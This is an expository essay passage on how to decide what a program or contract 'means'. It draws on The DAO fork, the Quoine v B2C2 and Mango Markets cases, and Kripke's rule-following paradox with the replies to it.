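Nobody claimed that Ethereum had run the program incorrectly. An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, argued that the withdrawal was legitimate because the code permitted it, and under The DAO's terms this was a serious argument. But Ethereum's developers wrote a change to the shared record that moved the ether to a refund program, and on 20 July most of the network adopted it. An informal vote had favoured the change by a large majority, but only a small share of all ether was used to vote. A minority rejected the change and kept the old record going as Ethereum Classic, where the withdrawal still stands. Both groups had the same program text and language rules, but they disagreed about whether the text should prevail over what investors had thought they were buying.

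In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether a party could undo trades that programs had made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it automatically. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, for use when the program had too little market data. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut off one of its programs from outside prices, and most of the usual offers disappeared. The exchange then forced some customers with outstanding loans to buy ether. Only B2C2's offers were left, so these customers paid about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

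The exchange's rules didn't allow it to reverse a completed trade, so Quoine argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake that B2C2 had known about. Programs don't know anything in the relevant sense, and the trades had taken place without human involvement. The majority therefore asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the price as a precaution, not to profit from an error he expected somebody to make, so Quoine lost. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

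The majority examined B2C2's intention rather than Quoine's, because the legal question was whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, not what the exchange was for. Quoine's staff certainly hadn't intended the exchange to sell ether at 250 times its price. They had assumed there would always be enough offers, and that assumption failed much as the one about landing gear did at Warsaw.

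The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on legal reform, published advice in 2021 on contracts written partly or wholly in code. It distinguished code that merely carries out an agreement from code that states the terms. If the parties agreed in English that a customer pays the sum of two prices, and a program charges her 5 when the prices are 68 and 57, the program has failed to carry out the agreement. If the code itself states the terms, a court has to interpret it. The Commission proposed asking what the code would mean to a "reasonable coder", a person who understands the programming language and knows the relevant background. If the test were instead what the code means to a working computer, whatever the program did on that computer would be right by definition.

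A criminal case in New York raised a similar question about the word "borrow". In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a token on Mango Markets, an automatic lending and trading platform, then used his inflated holdings as security to borrow about $110 million in cryptocurrency. He said publicly that he had been "using the protocol as designed". A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict in May 2025. He set aside two of the charges because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show that he had made a false statement to the platform. Prosecutors had argued that anyone who uses a function called "borrow" implies that he will repay the money. The judge wasn't persuaded that this was true on a platform that ran automatically and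 was open to anybody.

The acquittal shows how much can depend on whether people have stated a rule outside the code. It doesn't show that the platform worked as its developers wanted, because the prosecution had to prove deception, not a bug. Stated rules would matter in a similar way under the definition that Buda and colleagues propose, since a use that nobody has explicitly disallowed isn't yet an error. By that standard, the withdrawals from The DAO wouldn't count as errors either.

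These decisions draw on three standards: the text, the author's intention, and the understanding of a competent reader. To see how they differ, suppose two firms agree that one will pay the other whatever a routine called `add_prices` returns, but the programmer accidentally left an extra line in it. The table shows the payment under each standard when the prices are 68 and 57.

| Extra line | Text | Programmer's intention | Competent reader |
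|---|---|---|---|
| Return 5 if either number is 57 or more | 5 | 125 | 125, because nobody prices goods like this |
| Return 100 if the sum is above 100 | 100 | 125 | 100, because many sellers set a maximum charge |

Anyone can find out what the text requires by running the program. But if the text is the standard, a firm can't complain about an accident, however obvious. People may accept this in advance and change their minds when an accident happens, as most of The DAO's investors presumably did.

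The programmer's intention gives the answer he would regard as right in both rows. But the other firm has no access to it, and in the second row it had every reason to expect a limit of 100. He might also have planted the line with the 5 to cheat his customers, and then we wouldn't want his intention to count. English courts can correct a written contract that fails to record what the parties agreed, but one party's private intention isn't enough. A large program also has many authors, who may have wanted different things or never considered the case in dispute.

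A competent reader relies on evidence that both firms can see, which seems fairest between strangers. But her answer depends on what we let her read. For example, she would take the 5 seriously if the routine were called `score_hand`. She can also misjudge what the text does. Five days before the withdrawals from The DAO, a founder of the company that wrote its code assured investors that a newly discovered bug of this type put none of their money at risk. Most readers thought the program let each member take their share only once, so a reasonable coder would presumably have said it meant that.

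In the first row of the table, she rejects the 5 because she knows what people mean by adding prices. She and everyone else who might read the routine learned this from a finite number of sums.

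## What makes a rule mean addition

A cashier learns to add from a few hundred sums and then expects to get new ones right. If asked why 68 plus 57 is 125 and not 5, she will say that she is following the same rule as before. The shopkeeper will likewise say that she meant addition when she ordered an adder, so 5 is a mistake. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that either of them meant addition.

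### The argument and its two demands

Kripke found the argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where Wittgenstein remarks that no rule could determine what to do, because we can make any course of action out to agree with the rule. Verheggen notes that Kripke neither vouched for this reading of Wittgenstein nor endorsed the views he drew from it. For a cashier who has only ever added numbers below 57, the argument goes like this:

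1. Everything she has done with "+" fits both plus and quus.
2. If she meant plus, some fact about her behaviour or her mind made it plus and not quus.
3. That fact has to meet two demands. It must pick out one function, and it must show why she is justified in answering 125.
4. No fact about her meets both demands.
5. So she did not mean plus by "+".
6. The same reasoning applies to what she means now, to other words and to other people. So nobody means anything by any word.

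The sceptic begins with the past because she and the cashier need words with settled meanings to hold the conversation. In step 6, she drops the assumption that those words have settled meanings. Kripke gives the further example of "table", which might have meant "tabair", a table that isn't at the base of the Eiffel Tower or a chair that is.

Few philosophers dispute the first demand, since a word that nobody could use incorrectly would mean nothing. They disagree about the second. Some take it to mean that meaning plus obliges the cashier to answer 125. Others take it to mean only that her answer must not be an unjustified guess. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, defends a version of the second reading, on which a word's meaning must guide the speaker and make her use of it rational from her own point of view. He thinks this applies to language, which people use intentionally, but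 not to the mind's most basic ways of representing things, because acting intentionally already depends on those.

The shopkeeper ordered her adder in words, so she faces both demands. But the first matters more for deciding what counts as a bug, because if nothing picks out addition, she has no standard by which 5 is wrong.

### Rules for reading rules

The cashier might answer that her method for adding x and y is to put x marbles and y marbles in one heap and count the heap. Kripke replies that she has counted only finitely many heaps, so perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which fits all her counting so far. To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless it came from joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5.

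Defining addition by the column method doesn't answer the sceptic either. On a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, one member claimed that single-digit sums and carrying define "plus" precisely. The mathematician Tim Chow (2017) replied in *A Reductio of Witt* that, if so, any textbook would refute the sceptic, and it wouldn't matter that the speaker had added only small numbers. The sceptic can ask what "carry" meant, just as she asked about "+". *Kripkenstein*, a set of lecture slides, adds that many people who mean addition couldn't state a method for it, so meaning addition can't consist in being able to state one.

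The adder's specification has the same weakness. The recursion equations exclude quus only for a reader who already understands "every number" and "the next number". If a programmer takes "every number" to mean every number below 56, quus satisfies both equations, because the largest number he has to add is 56 (the next number after 55), and quus agrees with addition for numbers up to 56.

Or suppose he reads "the next number" in the usual way up to 124, but thinks that 5 comes after 124. To work out add(68, 57), he starts at 68 and counts up 57 steps. He reaches 124 after 56 steps, and the last step takes him to 5. His function isn't quus, because it gives 58 for 57 and 1. But it agrees with addition on every total up to 124, and on the numbers from 0 to 124 it satisfies both equations as he reads them. The difference would never show up in a year of sales with no price above 56.

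The shop could add a definition of "the next number" to its order, but he might misread the words in the definition. At some point he has to read a sentence without relying on another sentence to interpret it.

### Numbers after all the ordinary ones

Logicians have proved something that resembles the sceptic's claim. First-order arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It includes the recursion equations for addition, similar ones for multiplication, and a principle of induction for every property that its formal language can express. "First-order" means that the word "every" in an axiom ranges over numbers, and not over sets of numbers. In the 1930s the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem proved that these axioms have non-standard models, which are structures that make every axiom true but contain extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. The usual proof today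 has four steps:

1. Add a new name, c, to the language, and add infinitely many new axioms: c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, and so on.
2. The ordinary numbers satisfy any finite selection of the old and new axioms, as long as c names a large enough number.
3. By the compactness theorem, if every finite selection from a set of first-order sentences has a model, the whole set has one.
4. So some structure satisfies all the axioms together, and in it c is larger than every ordinary number.

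The proof still works if we start from every true first-order sentence about the ordinary numbers instead of from the axioms. So even an infinite list of such sentences can't single out the ordinary numbers. In the larger structure, c + 1 comes after c and c − 1 comes before it, but counting down from c never reaches 0. The recursion equations hold there too, and they give 68 + c a value that no finite number of steps from 68 can reach.

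This is like the sceptic's argument in that a body of sentences, like a body of past sums, leaves unintended readings open. But the axioms imply that 68 + 57 is 125, so it is 125 in every model, including the non-standard ones. The models differ in which numbers they contain, whereas plus and quus give different answers, 125 and 5, to this ordinary sum. The theorem also depends on the logical words, such as "not" and "every", keeping their usual roles. And we have to understand "finite" and "ordinary number" to call a model non-standard. The sceptic doubts that anyone has a settled meaning for these words either.

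In 1959 the American mathematician Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no program can compute addition in a non-standard model, however we encode its elements. Requiring addition to be computable therefore leaves only the ordinary numbers, but the requirement itself relies on the idea of "finitely many". A function is computable if some program always computes its value in finitely many steps, so a person who understood "finitely many" in an odd way would also misread the requirement.

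### What the cashier would have said

The cashier had never added 68 and 57 before today, but if somebody had asked her yesterday, she would have said 125. On the simplest dispositional theory, to mean plus by "+" is to be disposed to answer with the sum.

Kripke objects first that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose another cashier always forgets to carry and gives 115 for 68 and 57. The theory implies that he means some function other than addition and always computes it correctly. Third, the theory describes what she will say, while the meaning of "+" is supposed to determine what she should say.

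One reply to the first objection is that ordinary dispositions aren't limited in this way. A glass is fragile even though nobody will ever drop it near a distant star. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be just as it is now and break there, but the cashier would need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she has the potential to be a world champion.

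In 2020 the philosopher Jared Warren proposed a theory that does not need the enormous brain. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains it using column addition. Each column contains two digits and perhaps a carried 1, so only 200 different columns are possible, and the cashier can add them all. If the numbers had a trillion digits, she would die long before finishing, but she is disposed to add each column correctly if she reaches it. Warren calls these linked dispositions a composite disposition to give the sum. The serial adder handles long numbers in the same way.

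To deal with mistakes, Warren counts only the answers a person would give in the great majority of normal situations and would give again on checking. A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside the person is interfering with how their mind works, so answers given when drunk or exhausted don't count.

This is an improvement, but the sceptic can still ask how the columns fit together. We could take the cashier's answer to be the results of all the columns in order, or we could do that only for numbers of up to a trillion digits and take her answer to be 5 for anything longer. Her dispositions about single columns are the same either way. The natural reply, that nothing in her corresponds to the trillion-digit limit, relies on a preference for regular functions as well as on her dispositions.

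The cashier who forgets to carry also remains a problem for Warren's theory. If he is sober and gets 115 every time he checks, the theory implies that he means something other than addition. That might be true if he would stick to 115 whatever happened, but most people in his position would change their answer if somebody counted out the coins in front of them. This suggests that we should look at more than his answers to written sums. Henry Jackman recommends something like this in the volume that Verheggen edited for the fortieth anniversary of Kripke's book. He thinks Kripke was wrong to assume that a dispositional theory must tie each word to its own dispositions, and would instead interpret as a whole everything a speaker is disposed to say and do.

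The Stanford Encyclopedia also objects to Warren that the cashier might mean some odd function and give sums by mistake, so he has to define normal situations in a way that excludes this without mentioning what she means. This objection seems to beg the question, because on Warren's theory a person with the right dispositions couldn't mean the odd function. Guardo has a better objection, which holds even if the dispositions Warren relies on match addition perfectly. The cashier is now disposed to say 125 if sober, and perhaps also to say 5 if drunk. Warren has to explain why the first disposition determines what she means and the second doesn't, and it would be circular to answer that 125 is correct.

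The till that added when cool and failed when hot raised the same difficulty. Guardo points out that scientists who identify stored knowledge with states of the neocortex can justify choosing that part of the brain, for example with evidence from patients with brain injuries. Warren needs a comparable reason for choosing the sober answers. A shopkeeper has one, since she hires cashiers to charge the right price. But her reason depends on what she wants, and Warren set out to explain meaning without relying on such things.

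### Simplicity, naturalness and a feeling of adding

Kripke argues that we cannot answer the sceptic by pointing out that addition is simpler than quus. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic claims there is no fact for the hypotheses to be about. The cashier also knows what she means without looking for the simplest account of her past sums.

David Lewis appealed instead to naturalness, which doesn't depend on what anyone finds simple. He held that people mean the most natural candidate that fits what they do. Neither adding nor quadding is perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", because it does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. A person who meant quadding would need something in her that made her treat the two cases differently.

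Naturalness gave the wrong answer for the scoring machine that lacked its comparator, but it works much better for people. The staff of the games company, unlike the shop's staff, have talked about the limit of 57 and written it into their order, so quus fits their behaviour better than plus does.

Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties, such as electric charge, and functions on numbers. Carla Merino-Rajme argues that naturalness can't guide a speaker who has no access to it. Reiland accepts her point but doubts that it matters, because he thinks Lewis mainly wanted to explain the contents of thoughts, not how people follow rules.

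James Shaw gives a more modest reply in the anniversary volume. He takes the everyday idea of regularity from Wittgenstein and says that the speaker meant addition because it is the most regular way to continue the good answers that she and others have given. Unlike Lewis, he doesn't need a theory of which properties are natural. Shaw leaves the second demand aside, but on the first he seems to be right about quus, which hardly anyone would call a regular continuation. It is less clear what his account implies when both candidates are regular. Addition that wraps round at 2³² is also regular, and it agrees with ordinary addition on every sum the shop has ever done.

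The cashier knows that she has a headache because of how it feels, but Kripke, following Wittgenstein, thinks that she won't find a feeling of meaning addition if she looks for one, and that meaning quus might feel exactly the same. Even if she did find such a feeling, she couldn't work out from it what to say when a customer brings items priced at 68 and 57.

### Agreement instead of a fact

Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". To avoid it, he offers a "sceptical solution", modelled on David Hume's treatment of causes. In this solution, he accepts that no fact about the cashier makes it true that she means addition. He asks instead when people are entitled to say that she does, and how saying so is useful to them.

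People are entitled to say that someone means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for simple sums, and if her mistakes aren't bizarre. If she answered 115 for 68 + 57, it would pass as a slip in carrying, but 5 would make them wonder whether she had learned to add. Such judgments are useful because a shopkeeper who hears that a new cashier can add can put her on the till and expect the right totals. The practice depends on "the brute fact that we generally agree", according to a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation*.

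An obvious objection is that a community's use is finite too. One possible answer to the sceptic that Sider lists is that the cashier intends to use "+" as others do, and others have added 68 to 57. The sceptic can then move the limit from 57 to some number that nobody has ever added. A whole community can also make the same mistake. Wright (1984) concludes that a community does no better than a person alone at providing an objective meaning, one that settles in advance which uses are right.

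This refutes any definition of the correct answer as the one the community would give. Kripke's solution offers no such definition, since it denies that any fact, including facts about the community, picks out plus.

Boghossian's objection is more serious for Kripke. Suppose people use "she means addition" not to state a fact but to do something else, such as recommend her for the till. They can still use the sentence correctly or incorrectly, and the sceptic can ask what makes a use correct. If the rule is "say this only of people whose answers agree with yours", the sceptic can ask the same question about "agree", since everyone has so far applied that word to only finitely many cases.

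George Wilson thinks this misreads the solution. On his account, Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that there are facts about meaning, which are settled over time, and rejects only the idea that a speaker fixes a standard for all later uses before she makes them. Alexander Miller replies that the sceptic's challenge applies to these facts as well, and it does seem to, at least for sums that nobody ever does.

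### Meaning as a fact of its own

Perhaps meaning doesn't consist in some other fact. Several philosophers, including Boghossian and John McDowell, hold that facts about meaning or thought are of their own kind and can't be captured in other terms. Boghossian makes this claim about the contents of thoughts but finds it implausible for the meanings of words. Kripke calls the approach desperate because it leaves the state of meaning addition mysterious. He also doubts that any finite state of mind could rule out every quus-like interpretation.

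McDowell objects that the sceptic assumes whatever the cashier has in mind needs an interpretation before she can act on it. Each interpretation would then need another, as "add" needed "count". But a person trained to add usually just applies the rule. He must be right that the regress stops somewhere, because a programmer who needed a further document to understand each document would never write any code. This doesn't explain why the regress stops at addition and not at quus, but McDowell thinks nothing outside the practice could explain it.

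Boghossian later found a problem with this approach. Following a rule seems to involve inferring what it requires in a particular case. But inferring is itself rule-following, so each inference would require another. Miller denies that any step is needed between accepting a rule and applying it. In the anniversary volume, Olivia Sultanescu accepts that there is an inference but says that only someone already committed to the rule can justify it.

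Anandi Hattiangadi, in the same volume, argues that a world could match ours in every physical respect and still contain people who mean quus by "+". The till and the unfinished scoring machine had identical circuits, but the factory had different orders for them. Hattiangadi's two worlds would contain the same orders, conversations and brains, yet 5 would be a bug in only one of them, and no investigation of orders or brains could show which. This is hard to accept, and some philosophers who take meaning as basic reject it, denying that people could differ in what they mean without differing in any other way.

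Hannah Ginsborg looks for a position between reducing meaning to dispositions and treating facts about meaning as basic. On her account, to mean something by a word is to be disposed to use it in certain ways and to take those uses to be appropriate. A child who has heard "2, 4, 6, 8" may feel that 10 is the appropriate thing to say next, without having the rule "add 2" in mind. The account distinguishes the cashier from the till because, although both produce 125, only the cashier takes that answer to be appropriate.

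Ginsborg's account meets the second demand better than the first. The cashier has no attitude to sums of numbers too long for her to read, so she doesn't regard any answer to them as appropriate. The other cashier, who forgets to carry, regards the wrong answer, 115, as appropriate.

### A lesson from compilers

The logician Rohit Parikh approaches the problem through programming languages. Parikh, in *Language as Social Software*, compares what people mean with the mathematical meaning of a program, and how they behave with what a machine does when it runs the compiled version. The machine manipulates codes and not numbers. If m(n) is the code for the number n, and C is the compiled program, then C correctly computes a function f if

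C(m(n)) = m(f(n))

In words, if we encode a number and run the program, we should get the code for the right answer.

Suppose a machine stores each number as a row of a's, and its program joins two rows. If a row of n letters stands for n, the program adds. It joins aa and aaa to give aaaaa, or 2 + 3 = 5. But someone who wants to avoid using an empty row for 0 might write n as a row of n + 1 letters. The same three rows then stand for 1, 2 and 4, and the program computes x + y + 1. Parikh gives a similar example with multiplication, where a program that computes 2 × 3 = 6 under one code computes a different function under another, giving 5 for 1 and 2.

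We can't work out which function a machine computes by watching it, just as we can't from the voltages in a circuit. Parikh says the same of source code, since nothing in a program's text shows that × means multiplication or that we should read from left to right. He also denies that the community's usage can settle the question, since that usage is correct only relative to a prior purpose or specification. He suggests treating a theory of what people mean as something like a high-level language for describing their behaviour. Such a theory is often very useful, but more than one may work, or none.

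Some behaviour considerably narrows what a speaker could mean. Parikh imagines English with "potato" and "tomato" swapped. A machine that answers written questions about how many "potatoes" Jane has will answer equally well in either language. But a shopper who asks for "potatoes" and hands back tomatoes shows which language she speaks. Similarly, a customer who pays 125 for goods priced at 68 and 57 acts in a way that fits plus but not quus.

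Parikh's equation is no answer to the sceptic, however, because it contains f. Anyone who uses it to check a compiler must already have a particular function in mind, and the sceptic asks what makes that function, rather than another, the one they have in mind.

### What happens to bugs

If the sceptic is right, no fact about the shopkeeper makes 5 a mistake, so she can't strictly say that the till fails to do what she meant. But if the supplier says "perhaps you meant quus", no fact makes that true either. If the sceptical solution works, the staff can still send the till back, because they all say 125. A proof that the program adds will also still convince its readers, but only because they agree about what follows from what, not because they share a meaning that settled the matter in advance.

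If Kripke's argument fails, and some fact determined that the client ordered addition, then a program that returns 5 for prices of 68 and 57 was wrong from the day the programmer delivered it, even if nobody ever enters those prices. Programmers already assume this, and it gives them no new way to find bugs. Nor could a programmer use any of the replies to Kripke to work out whether a client wanted duplicates removed from a list.

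In ordinary disputes about bugs, people take shared meanings for granted. Bloch and the people who blamed Java's integers agreed on what averaging two positions in a list means. Both sides in the argument over The DAO understood the difference between taking a share once and taking it repeatedly. In each case, they disagreed about which of two things a program should do, and they needed shared meanings to state that disagreement.

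People occasionally agree for years on how to apply a rule, then meet a new case and don't know how to go on. Programming languages had long given the same length for plain English words, such as 4 for "till". Then phones began to display a family of three as one picture, which the computer stores as a man, a woman and a girl with two invisible joining characters between them. Python gives the length of this picture as 5, JavaScript as 8 and Swift as 1. All three ways of counting had always given 4 for "till". If a programmer had written "at most 20 characters" in a specification years earlier, their intention may not have settled which count to use, so somebody had to choose one.
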